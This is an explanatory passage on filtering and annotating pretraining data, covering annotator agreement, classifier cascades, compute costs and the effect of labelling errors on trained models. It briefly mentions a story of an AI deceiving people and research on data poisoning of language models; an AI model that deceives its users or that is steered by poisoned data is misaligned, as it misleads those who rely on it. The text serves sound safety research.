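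A small edit to the passage can change one answer without changing the others. If the last sentence reported that the hospital needed until March to repair the damage, the author would no longer seem to approve of what the AI did. If a night manager had hidden the old system and lied about it instead, the passage would describe human dishonesty and matter less to a study of how text portrays AI. Separate answers would let a developer keep cautionary tales about AI and remove only the stories that celebrate its misconduct, though it is not yet clear that this would be the right choice. The added documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues differed mainly in what the AI did, so the results don't show how much the author's approval matters.

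Expressing dislike of an AI product is also different from describing AI misconduct. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified Reddit posts by the attitude they express towards the chatbot they mention and found 38% negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. A complaint about access or reliability counts as negative, but it gives a model no example of an AI deceiving anyone. A filter that removed all negative text about AI would remove these complaints too.

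### How far people agree on the answers

Several recent projects have measured human agreement on questions like these. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, labelled Reddit posts for toxicity and then separately for their target, such as AI systems, AI companies, or people who support or oppose AI. Under their rules, criticism of an AI company is toxic only if it is rude or insulting. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, rated three-sentence passages from an earlier version of the Dolma corpus. Their questions about agency included how far a passage presents events from a character's perspective and how central conflict is to it.

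Other projects have labelled values directly. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had people choose which of Schwartz's ten values was the main one in each of 1,000 Russian texts. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) analysed 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled by moral foundation. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) first labelled whether a passage moralises, then labelled its values, its demands and the people involved.

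| Question | Source | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post toxic? | Zhang and colleagues | Kappa 0.69 |
| Whom does a toxic post attack? | Zhang and colleagues | Kappa 0.78 |
| What is the post's attitude to the chatbot? | Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Alpha 0.71 |
| How central are a character's perspective, feelings and conflicts? | Johnson and colleagues | Alpha 0.75 |
| Does the passage moralise? | *The Moralization Corpus* | Kappa 0.71 |
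| Which value is most prominent? | *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Kappa 0.58 |
| Which moral foundations are present? | *Learning Moral Diversity* | Alpha low to moderate |

The figures come from different texts and slightly different statistics, so small gaps between them mean little. But people seem to agree better on who is involved and what the writer's attitude is than on which value is at stake. Among the moral foundations, agreement was lowest for authority, loyalty and purity. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern with evaluative language. Annotators often agreed moderately on whether a sentence evaluated something, but much less on the type of evaluation. Average agreement was lowest for "Judgement", the category for evaluations of people's conduct, which is close to what a value rubric measures.

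Annotators disagree partly because they have to choose a single value for each text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two people chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, but at least one of them chose the reference label, which two models had selected, for 95%. So many disagreements were probably between two reasonable answers, and a rubric that let annotators mark several values would avoid some of them.

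Models can come close to human agreement on the more concrete questions. The best model that Zhang and colleagues tested had a kappa of 0.72 with human labels for toxicity. Its kappa for the target was 0.59, partly because mistakes about whether a post was toxic produced wrong targets. Johnson and colleagues had a Gemma model label 25,000 passages, used them to train a distilled classifier, and then ran the classifier on about 13 million passages. The classifier's average alpha with human ratings of agency and setting was 0.68, compared with 0.71 for the three large models they tested. However, 85% of the passages that people rated came from text that another classifier had marked as probably narrative, so the agreement may not hold for ordinary web pages. The ratings also do not identify fiction, since a memoir can score as high as a novel.

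The choice of annotator model can still change the labels a lot. Piper and Pearman had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash state the moral of each news article and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted 13 keywords as cautionary, including "risk" and "safety" but also "trust", which could equally describe a story about an AI people had come to trust. Human raters found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, so both models passed a check of individual labels. But the odds that an article received a cautionary keyword were about half as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini. Chinese and North American outlets differed by a similar amount. Changing annotator models partway through a corpus could therefore create a difference between the two parts about as large as the one between the two regions' news.

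## Accuracy against cost at a trillion tokens

Different annotator models give different labels, so a developer would ideally run the most accurate one on every document, but few can afford to. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The most accurate classifier they tested was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. The team instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

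### Anthropic's comparison

The team tried five kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Sonnet applies a written policy on what counts as harmful | High |
| Held-out loss | Measures how much better a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document than an ordinary model does | High |
| Fine-tuned | A small model learns from labelled examples | Moderate |
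| fastText | Learns which words and pairs of words go with harmful text | Orders of magnitude below the fine-tuned model |
| Named entities | Measures how densely a document uses names from a list | Lowest |

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it had language models write some. For the harmless examples, Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark. For the harmful ones, a version of Sonnet that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

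This test is easier than classifying a real corpus because it contains no news reports, patents or textbook chapters that mention a dangerous subject in passing. The harmful and harmless texts also came from different versions of the model and different sets of questions, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by style or topic. Sonnet also had the advantage of judging text that versions of itself had written. A gap of 0.02 on this test is therefore weak evidence about which classifier is better on web pages.

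The team then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. With the small classifier and a suitable threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. General knowledge, science, prose and code showed no significant loss, and the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret.

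Adding the prompted Sonnet to the small model as a two-step filter made the filter worse, with WMDP accuracy slightly higher than with no filtering at all. The ranking on the synthetic test set did not carry over to training. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the test set, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than a prompt does. Adding the list of names to the small model did not consistently help either.

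The team also read samples of flagged documents and judged them to be correct, but it published no figure for precision on the corpus.

### Cascades

Anthropic's two-step filter is an example of a cascade, in which a cheap scorer handles every document and passes the doubtful ones to a better scorer. If the cheap scorer costs c₁ per document, the better one costs c₂, and the cheap one escalates a share e of all documents, then

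average cost per document = c₁ + e × c₂

Overall recall is the product of the two stages' recall, because the better scorer only scores documents that the cheap one escalates. Developers therefore want very high recall from the cheap scorer. They can tolerate many false alarms from it, because the better scorer can clear them.

*Deep Ignorance*, the project that filtered out text related to biological threats, is the best-documented cascade for harmful text. Its pretraining corpus held 410 million web documents. To build a blocklist, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target topics, then check each term's relevance. They dropped terms also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents containing at least two of these terms went on to the next stage. These made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the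 midtraining documents, which included a larger share of scientific text.

The next stage was ModernBERT-Large, a model with about 0.4 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 documents. They set the threshold for counting a document as harmful at a probability of 0.0105. Even with this low threshold, the classifier cleared nearly half of the midtraining documents it received, which cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

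The researchers compared the number of operations each step required with the number needed to train their 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| Step | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic examples for the classifier | 0.42% |
| Labelling web documents with Llama | 0.14% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
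| Scoring escalated pretraining documents | 0.22% |
| Scoring escalated midtraining documents | 0.02% |
| Total | 0.83% |

Preparing the classifier took more than twice as much compute as running it. Most of that preparation needs to be done only once, so preparing and running the classifier would together take a smaller share of the compute in a larger training run.

The blocklist had 98% recall on both of the project's test sets, but neither set could measure how many harmful web documents it missed. One consisted of scientific papers, the kind of document the blocklist's terms came from, and rewritten versions of those papers. The other added web documents that Llama had labelled, but the researchers had taken these from documents the blocklist had already escalated, so it could hardly have missed any. The published figures imply that it missed about 194 harmful documents in each set,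 and therefore none of the 1,027 harmful web documents that the larger set added. Labelling a random sample of the documents that the blocklist let through would give a real estimate of how many it misses.

The trained models' scores suggest that the misses did limited damage. On WMDP biology questions that models could not answer from the choices alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%. A model trained without any document that matched the blocklist scored 34.7%, and one whose midtraining data also went through the classifier scored 33.9%. The classifier therefore kept some harmless text without any clear loss of protection. This preserved little general ability, because removing every document that matched the blocklist lowered average scores on general benchmarks by less than one point. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the team concluded that filtering too little is a more common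 problem than filtering too much.

A weaker first-stage filter can discard a lot of useful text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a French medical corpus in which a language model rejected 27.5% of documents as non-medical before rewriting the rest. To reduce calls to that model, the researchers screened documents using existing scores for educational quality and density of medical terms. The screen avoided 23.1% of the calls and kept 89% of the medical documents. Medical documents made up 72.5% of the total, so the 11% of them that were lost were about 8% of all documents. About a third of what the screen discarded (8 points out of 23) was text the language model would have accepted.

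### Estimating the share of training compute

A simple rule gives the approximate cost of scoring a corpus before anyone rents a machine. When a model reads a token, each of its parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as reading. If the scorer has S parameters and reads Tₛ tokens, and the model being trained has N parameters and trains on T tokens, then

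scoring ≈ 2 × S × Tₛ operations

training ≈ 6 × N × T operations

and dividing one by the other gives

scoring / training ≈ S / (3N) × Tₛ / T

When the scorer reads exactly the tokens used for training, the ratio of scoring compute to training compute depends on the size of the scorer relative to the model being trained, not on the size of the corpus.

| Scorer | Share when training a 3B model | Share when training a 70B model |
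|---|---|---|
| 0.4B classifier | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 7B annotator | 78% | 3.3% |
| 70B annotator | 778% | 33% |

These figures cover reading only. An annotator that writes out its answer costs more, often far more.

The table shows why small research projects depend on distilled classifiers, while a developer training a very large model could consider running a 7-billion-parameter annotator on the whole corpus. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) similarly points out that its annotations take the same compute whatever the size of the model trained on them, and that they can be used for many models. They took about three days on eight H100 processors, or 576 GPU-hours.

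The ratio Tₛ / T matters when a filter is strict. Penedo and colleagues scored 15 trillion tokens to obtain the 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. For a model trained once on those 1.3 trillion tokens, the scoring share would be 11.5 times the figure in the table. The share is lower if the model trains on the same text several times, which adds training compute but no scoring compute. It is also lower if the training run repeats some calculations to save memory, as many do. The *Deep Ignorance* runs used 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of 6.

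By the same rule, running ModernBERT on all 550 billion tokens would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1.4% of training compute. That project's blocklist reduced this to 0.25%. Either amount is manageable, so the cascade was convenient but not essential. With a 70-billion-parameter annotator in place of ModernBERT, the blocklist would have reduced annotation from about 245% of training compute to about 43%. A cascade is most useful when its final stage needs a lot of compute, but even then the total may remain too high.

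The saving is smaller than the escalation rate suggests because the escalated documents were longer than average. ModernBERT received only 8.42% of the documents but processed about 17% of the pretraining tokens, an estimate derived from the operations reported for scoring. A longer document has more chances to contain two listed terms.

### Checking the estimates against real jobs

Minder and colleagues published GPU-hours for a classifier, an annotator model and a training run, all on Nvidia GH200 chips. Each GPU performed about 415 trillion operations per second while pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model. The table uses that speed in the simple rule.

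| Job | Estimated GPU-hours | Actual GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens | 616 | 579 |
| Pretraining the 3B model on 500 billion tokens | 6,020 | 6,300 |
| Reading and commenting on 51.4 million documents | 215 (reading only) | 13,012 |

The rule works well for training, but its match for the classifier is partly luck. A small model usually uses a chip less efficiently than a training run does, but the classification job skipped many duplicate documents, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Classification took 9.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Scaled down to the 500 billion tokens the model trained on, it would have taken 4.0%, close to the 4.4% in the earlier table.

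For the comments, the rule's estimate is too low by a factor of 60. The annotator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so reading 51.4 million documents averaging 1,041 tokens should have taken little compute. The job took much more because each request also included long instructions and the whole constitution, and because the model wrote an analysis of each text as well as a comment, which averaged 53 tokens. The software could reuse some of the work on the instructions and constitution between requests.

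Generating text is slow because a model produces one token at a time. It can process a thousand input tokens in parallel, but to generate a thousand it has to fetch its parameters from memory for each one. While the annotator was generating text, the GPUs used only 5% to 15% of their arithmetic capacity because they spent most of the time waiting for memory.

Commenting on about a tenth of the documents took twice as much compute as pretraining the model. At the same rate, annotating all 500 million documents would have taken around 127,000 GPU-hours, or 20 times as much as pretraining. Minder and colleagues spread the compute across more work by using the comments in several models and releasing them for others. The classifier's low precision increased the compute needed, since each wrongly flagged document still needed a comment.

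Counting operations can also miss time when hardware sits idle. The *Deep Ignorance* filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,632. Filtering used 0.83% as many operations as training but 18% as much GPU time. The most likely reason is that the GPUs sat idle while CPUs searched for keywords and loaded text. A developer who rents complete machines pays for that idle time, although running the keyword search on cheaper machines first would avoid much of it.

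### Ten annotator models and what tuning saved

Before choosing Qwen, Minder and colleagues timed roughly ten annotator models on short tests and extrapolated to 102 million documents, about twice the number they eventually annotated. The estimates ranged from 10,800 to 1.7 million GPU-hours. Four models then wrote comments on the same 5,000 test documents for the Kimi K2.5 judge to accept or reject.

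| Annotator | GPU-hours before tuning | GPU-hours after tuning | Comments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,800 | No tuning needed | 90.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37,500 | 21,900 | 95.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50,500 | 28,800 | 93.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68,400 | 28,900 | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 89,900 | 32,000 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 234,600 | 88,900 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,700,000 | – | – |

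The total number of parameters is a poor guide to what an annotator will cost. The cheapest model in the table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion parameters, more than the model the team chose. But it uses only about 5 billion for each token and fits on a single GPU, so four copies could run side by side on each machine.

Tuning reduced the cost estimates by 42% to 64%. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the whole saving came from running a separate copy of the model on each of a machine's four GPUs instead of splitting one copy across them. For GLM-4.5-Air, storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 cut the cost by almost a factor of three. For Qwen, storing part of the model's working memory more compactly roughly doubled the number of documents it could process at once.

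Most of these changes should have little effect on the labels, but the team corrupted the output when it also stored Qwen's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits. Anyone who tunes an annotator this way should therefore compare its labels as well as its speed before and after.

Qwen took 13,012 GPU-hours to process 51.4 million documents. At that rate, 102 million would take about 25,800 GPU-hours, 18% more than the last estimate of 21,900 in the table. An earlier trial run on 10 million documents had taken 2,631 GPU-hours, a similar rate.

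Choosing Qwen over gpt-oss-120b roughly doubled the expected cost and raised the acceptance rate by 4.8 points. Most of the gain was on harmful text. On benign documents, the judge accepted 96% to 98% of every finalist's comments. On documents the classifier had scored 4 for harm, it accepted about 91% of Qwen's comments, 84% to 86% of those from gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron, and 77% of GLM-4.5-Air's. Using gpt-oss-120b for the benign half of the documents would have been nearly as good and cut the estimated total cost by about a quarter. The team used one model throughout, which avoids a difference in style between comments on harmful and benign text that the trained model might have picked up.

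Kimi K2.5 would have needed far too much compute to annotate the corpus. Annotating just the 51.4 million documents in the final run would have taken about 860,000 GPU-hours, 136 times as many as pretraining. It was practical as a judge because it only had to read samples.

### The $46 million estimate

Prices for commercial models lead to the same conclusion. In the LittleLearner project, Li and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling FineWeb-Edu at $46 million. That figure covers three labelling methods, with a majority vote to combine their answers.

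| Method | Cost per sample | Cost for 6.95 billion samples |
|---|---|---|
| Three original prompts | $0.0035 | $24.3 million |
| The same three after automatic optimisation | $0.0014 | $9.7 million |
| One optimised prompt that reasons step by step | $0.0017 | $11.8 million |
| All of them | $0.0066 | $45.9 million |

None of the methods was much more accurate than the others, so using the cheapest would have lost little accuracy. Optimising the three prompts reduced their cost by 60%. Adding two worked examples for each school level doubled the cost without improving accuracy.

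The cheapest way of labelling every sample would have cost $9.7 million, over a thousand times as much as training the 5-billion-parameter LittleLearner model. Training took 100 hours on eight B200 processors, or 800 GPU-hours, which comes to $8,000 at a generous $10 per GPU-hour.

Li and colleagues instead used a cascade that took less compute. It applied a rule based on the age at which people typically learn each word, then fastText, and finally a ModernBERT classifier, which ran on only about 266 million samples, or 4% of the total. If fastText took one unit of compute per sample and ModernBERT took 50, running fastText on everything and ModernBERT on the 266 million would take about 20 billion units, compared with 348 billion for running ModernBERT on everything. The actual reduction was probably larger than this factor of 17, because the word rule had already removed some samples before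 fastText ran.

### Writing less

The length of a model's output can affect labeling speed more than the model's size. Essential AI measured both effects for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens. Each of its 23.6 billion documents has labels in 12 categories, including subject, page type and depth of reasoning. The company started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained a version with 0.5 billion parameters to imitate its labels. The last column below applies the measured speeds to the whole corpus.

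| Model | Instructions in prompt | Output | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Yes | 791 tokens | 1.4 | 4.7 million |
| 32B | No | 51 tokens | 6.3 | 1.0 million |
| 0.5B | Yes | 791 tokens | 5.1 | 1.3 million |
| 0.5B | Yes | 51 tokens | 50.9 | 129,000 |
| 0.5B | No | 51 tokens | 70.3 | 93,000 |
| 0.5B | No | None (scores only) | 189.2 | 35,000 |

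Making the model 64 times smaller made it only 3.6 times faster, because it still had to generate 791 tokens per document. Cutting the output to 51 tokens made the small model another ten times faster. Removing the instructions, which it no longer needed because it had learned the task during fine-tuning, made it another 1.4 times faster. Essential AI used that version, and the actual job took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X chips, very close to the estimate.

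The last row describes a model that outputs scores directly through an added layer instead of generating text. Essential AI did not use this design but noted that it would have been 2.7 times faster. The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and SafeLM both work this way. They took about 400 and 500 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, respectively, compared with 3,750 for *Essential-Web v1.0*, though the chips differ and *Essential-Web v1.0* has twelve kinds of label instead of one.

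Shorter output is harder to check, because a label without a reason doesn't show whether the model misread the page or misapplied the rubric. The label may also be less accurate when a prompted model has to answer without working through the text first. *Essential-Web v1.0* largely avoided that loss because the 32B model wrote out its full answers when labelling the training examples, and the small model learned only the final labels. In the company's tests, removing the instructions and shortening the output caused little or no loss of accuracy.

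Shrinking the model only slightly reduced its average agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on random pages, from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.71, but agreement on some labels changed substantially, in both directions.

| Category | 32B model | 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from converting the page to text | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Educational level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Broad subject | 0.88 | 0.88 |
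| Depth of reasoning | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The small model is much worse for removing badly extracted pages than its average suggests. Its improvements over the large model are harder to explain, since it learned from the large model's labels. Training on millions of examples may have smoothed out inconsistencies in those labels, but the small model may also have learned to favour common labels that the two reference models favour.

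A larger annotator is not always better. Qwen2.5-72B had an average kappa of 0.70, below the 32B model's 0.74, and ran at less than half the speed. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.80 but processed only 0.54 documents per second per GPU, so labelling the whole corpus with it would have taken about 12 million GPU-hours.

### Reading less

Truncation, where the scorer reads only part of each document, saves compute in proportion to the text skipped. It works well for attributes that are fairly uniform across a document. A few hundred words are often enough to tell whether a page is in French, is about medicine or comes from a textbook.

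The position of those words in the document matters. For its measure of medical terms, *Where Does the Signal Live?* used the middle 512 tokens of each document, because menus, notices and other standard text tend to appear at the beginning and end. A scorer that reads the first 512 tokens might score mostly a site's navigation links.

Harmful passages are much easier to miss. Suppose a 5,000-token document contains one harmful 200-token passage at a random position. A scorer that reads one 512-token block has about a 7% chance of seeing the entire passage, whether the block comes from the beginning, middle or end. Reading several blocks from different parts of the document would help, but scoring the whole document in pieces is the most reliable solution. The ModernBERT classifier in *Deep Ignorance* did this, flagging a document if any piece passed the threshold. Scoring every piece loses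 the saving from truncation and again raises the risk of false alarms in long documents.

Truncation can also remove text that a distilled classifier's training labels depend on. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German web text, used Llama 3.3 70B to score 500,000 pages from up to 4,096 tokens of each, then trained classifiers to predict those scores from at most 1,024 tokens. If a page begins well and turns into advertising after 1,500 tokens, Llama may give it a low score because of text that the classifier never receives. The classifier would then learn to associate good opening text with low scores, which makes its predictions less accurate even on short pages. Giving both models the same text would avoid this, but either the classifier would be slower or the labels would be less informed.

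Removing duplicates before scoring loses less accuracy. Dolma 3 deliberately repeats its better documents between two and seven times. Minder and colleagues scored each document once within each shard (one of the 20,000 files in their pool), then copied the score to its duplicates, so a document that appeared five times in a shard needed one classifier run instead of five. The classifier still scored copies in different shards separately, so finding duplicates across the whole pool might have saved more.

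Copying a score is harmless when two documents are identical, because a classifier would normally give them the same score. Near-duplicates are riskier. Two versions of a page may differ only in a comment at the bottom, and that comment may be the only harmful part. A score copied from the clean version would let the harmful version through.

Minder and colleagues had the annotator write a new comment for each duplicate instead of saving work in the same way. This gave the model more varied comments to learn from, but it meant paying for up to seven comments on the same text. Reusing one comment would have lowered the project's largest bill, at the risk that the model would memorise the repeated wording.

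## What labelling errors do to the trained model

A scorer that uses less compute usually makes more mistakes, and measures such as F1 do not show how those mistakes affect the model trained on its labels. Training models on labels of known quality tests this directly. Rathi and Radford (2026) did so in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, trying to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They then corrupted their labels to measure how much worse the filter became.

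### Filtering single tokens

Most filters accept or reject whole documents. Rathi and Radford also built a filter that works on single tokens, because removing a correctly labelled document can still discard a lot of good text. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filters also leave medical sentences in the documents they keep, since only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens.

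The study tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in place but excludes them from the training objective, so the model can use them as context without learning to predict them. Token removal also excludes them from the objective, but replaces each one with a placeholder.

Labels for single tokens are hard to obtain. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, the tool Castillo and colleagues used to label text segments. The autoencoder splits the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B into about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature in words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

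A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one of the features was active at all, and this step repeated until no more tokens were added. This can mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical instead of just "catheter".

To label the full corpus, the researchers trained a distilled classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two small language models, one running forwards through the text and the other backwards, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on the words on both sides. The final version had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, measured against the autoencoder's labels. A classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a bigger general-purpose model, reached 0.812.

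### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured the filter's effect by comparing filtered and unfiltered models that predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to match it

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. In this kind of training, compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, so each slowdown also corresponds to a reduction in model size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary 22-million-parameter model would. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 330 million parameters.

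The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a fitted line beyond the data. Exam questions provide a check that does not depend on that line. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and did no worse in other subjects.

The slowdown measures what a model learned in pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach it the subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated both kinds of filtering and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For models of about 1 billion parameters, this took 100,000 tokens (roughly one novel) after document filtering and 230,000 (roughly two novels) after token filtering. Token filtering was again better, but only by a factor of about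 two. Some of this quick recovery may come from learning the style of medical papers, so it probably overstates how fast the knowledge returns.

### Adding errors on purpose

To test the effect of bad labels, Rathi and Radford flipped each label with a fixed probability r, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. Their classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, so the total error rate was

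error rate = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate to about 19%. The slowdown fell as a power of the error rate, so the first additional errors reduced it the most. Under an exact power law, raising the error rate from 11% to 22% reduces the slowdown by the same factor as raising it from 22% to 44%.

Random flips mix two kinds of error. If a filter is meant to remove medical text, which makes up 20% of a corpus, flipping one correct label in ten leaves in medical tokens equal to 2% of the corpus and removes non-medical tokens equal to 8%. A real scorer's mistakes also tend to cluster, unlike random flips. A classifier that fails to recognise dentistry as medical leaves that whole subject in the corpus, while a filter with randomly flipped labels still removes most of every medical subject.

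In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied the number of missed documents separately from other labelling errors. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish while trying to prevent it from learning Spanish. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a few Spanish stories.

Their alternative keeps the Spanish text in training but directs what the model learns from it into a small reserved set of parameters, which the researchers delete afterwards. Most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish also ended up in those parameters. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, yet after the deletion the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In a larger test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia,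 the method reduced general performance by about as much as training with 5% less compute would.

It is unclear whether larger models tolerate more labelling errors. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because research on data poisoning suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. These positions are compatible, because Rathi and Radford measured effectiveness as a slowdown relative to an unfiltered model, which also improves with scale. Their filtered models still became better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

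### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold can partly make up for an imperfect classifier. Suppose 20% of tokens are medical, and a lower threshold raises recall from 90% to 99% while the share of good tokens wrongly flagged rises from 3% to 38%. The medical text that remains after filtering falls tenfold, from 2% of the original corpus to 0.2%, while the remaining good text falls by about a third.

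Rathi and Radford tested thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filtering gave a better balance between weak medical performance and strong general performance if the models were large enough. But at any given size, stricter filtering also made models worse at everything other than medicine. They reason that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and that a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains.

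The paper concludes that even a poor classifier can make a good filter given enough compute. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment used the best classifier, with its threshold lowered. A poor classifier would have to flag more good text to reach the same recall. If it gave some medical passages very low scores, no usable threshold would catch them.

### Learning from weak labels

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a strong classifier can learn from a weak one's labels. They had a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model label new text, then used those labels to train a classifier built on their 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one with token labels but was consistently worse than it with document labels.

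The paper does not explain the difference, but the number of examples may be part of it. The full training set had 8.2 million tokens from only 128,000 documents, and a weak classifier's inconsistent mistakes can partly cancel out over millions of examples. Correct labels on a word like "virus" can also offset a wrong label on it in one sentence, while a wrong label on a document has less to offset it. Training a token classifier on only 128,000 tokens would test the first explanation. If it still improved on its teacher, the number of examples would not be the reason.

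Token classifiers also worked well with coarse labels. When the researchers gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse than those trained on the autoencoder's labels, but the gap in filtering performance widened as models grew. Coarse labels could still help with scoring harm or values, where a developer may have labelled documents but no suitable autoencoder features.

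### How much harmful text a good filter leaves

Suppose that 5% of a 500-billion-token corpus is harmful, which is 25 billion tokens.

| Recall | Harmful tokens left in the corpus |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 billion |
| 95% | 1.25 billion |
| 99% | 250 million |
| 99.9% | 25 million |

If the scorer with 95% recall also flags 3% of the harmless text, it removes 14.25 billion harmless tokens. The harmful share of the corpus drops from 5% to about 0.27%, but the remaining 1.25 billion harmful tokens are still slightly more than the whole corpus of stories that Shilov and colleagues used. If the number of harmful documents matters more than their share, as the poisoning research suggests, 95% recall offers less protection than it appears to.

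### Which error costs more

The best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a document is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful document and F the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

flag if p > F / (F + M)

If the *Deep Ignorance* classifier's probabilities are accurate, its threshold of 0.0105 weights missing a harmful document about 94 times as heavily as removing a harmless one.

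Such a high ratio can make sense for removal when the target is dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn that knowledge from a missed document, while other pages often cover what a wrongly removed page contained. False flags do more harm when text is scarce. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute and limited data, training without a quality filter worked best, and that models benefited even from documents with their words shuffled. The paper studied low-quality text, and Mohri accepts that convincing falsehoods could still do harm. But the results suggest that a developer who already trains repeatedly on all the available text loses useful training data with every false flag.

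With tagging, a wrongly flagged document stays in training but makes the tag less accurate. In the example above, 14.25 billion of the 38 billion flagged tokens, or 37.5%, would be harmless. This matters little if the developer generates text using only the "good" tag, as Korbak and colleagues did, unless the false flags cluster on a subject and make it rare in text tagged as good. Missed harmful documents are worse, because they are tagged as good.

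False warning tags matter more when the developer uses the tag to block generated text. Sam and colleagues tested SafeBeam, a search method that keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the tag. A model trained on false tags would learn to assign the tag a higher probability after similar harmless text, and SafeBeam would discard that text. The method worked best when the tags were present from the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer exposure strengthens the model's association between the tag and harmful content, but they did not vary the tags' accuracy.

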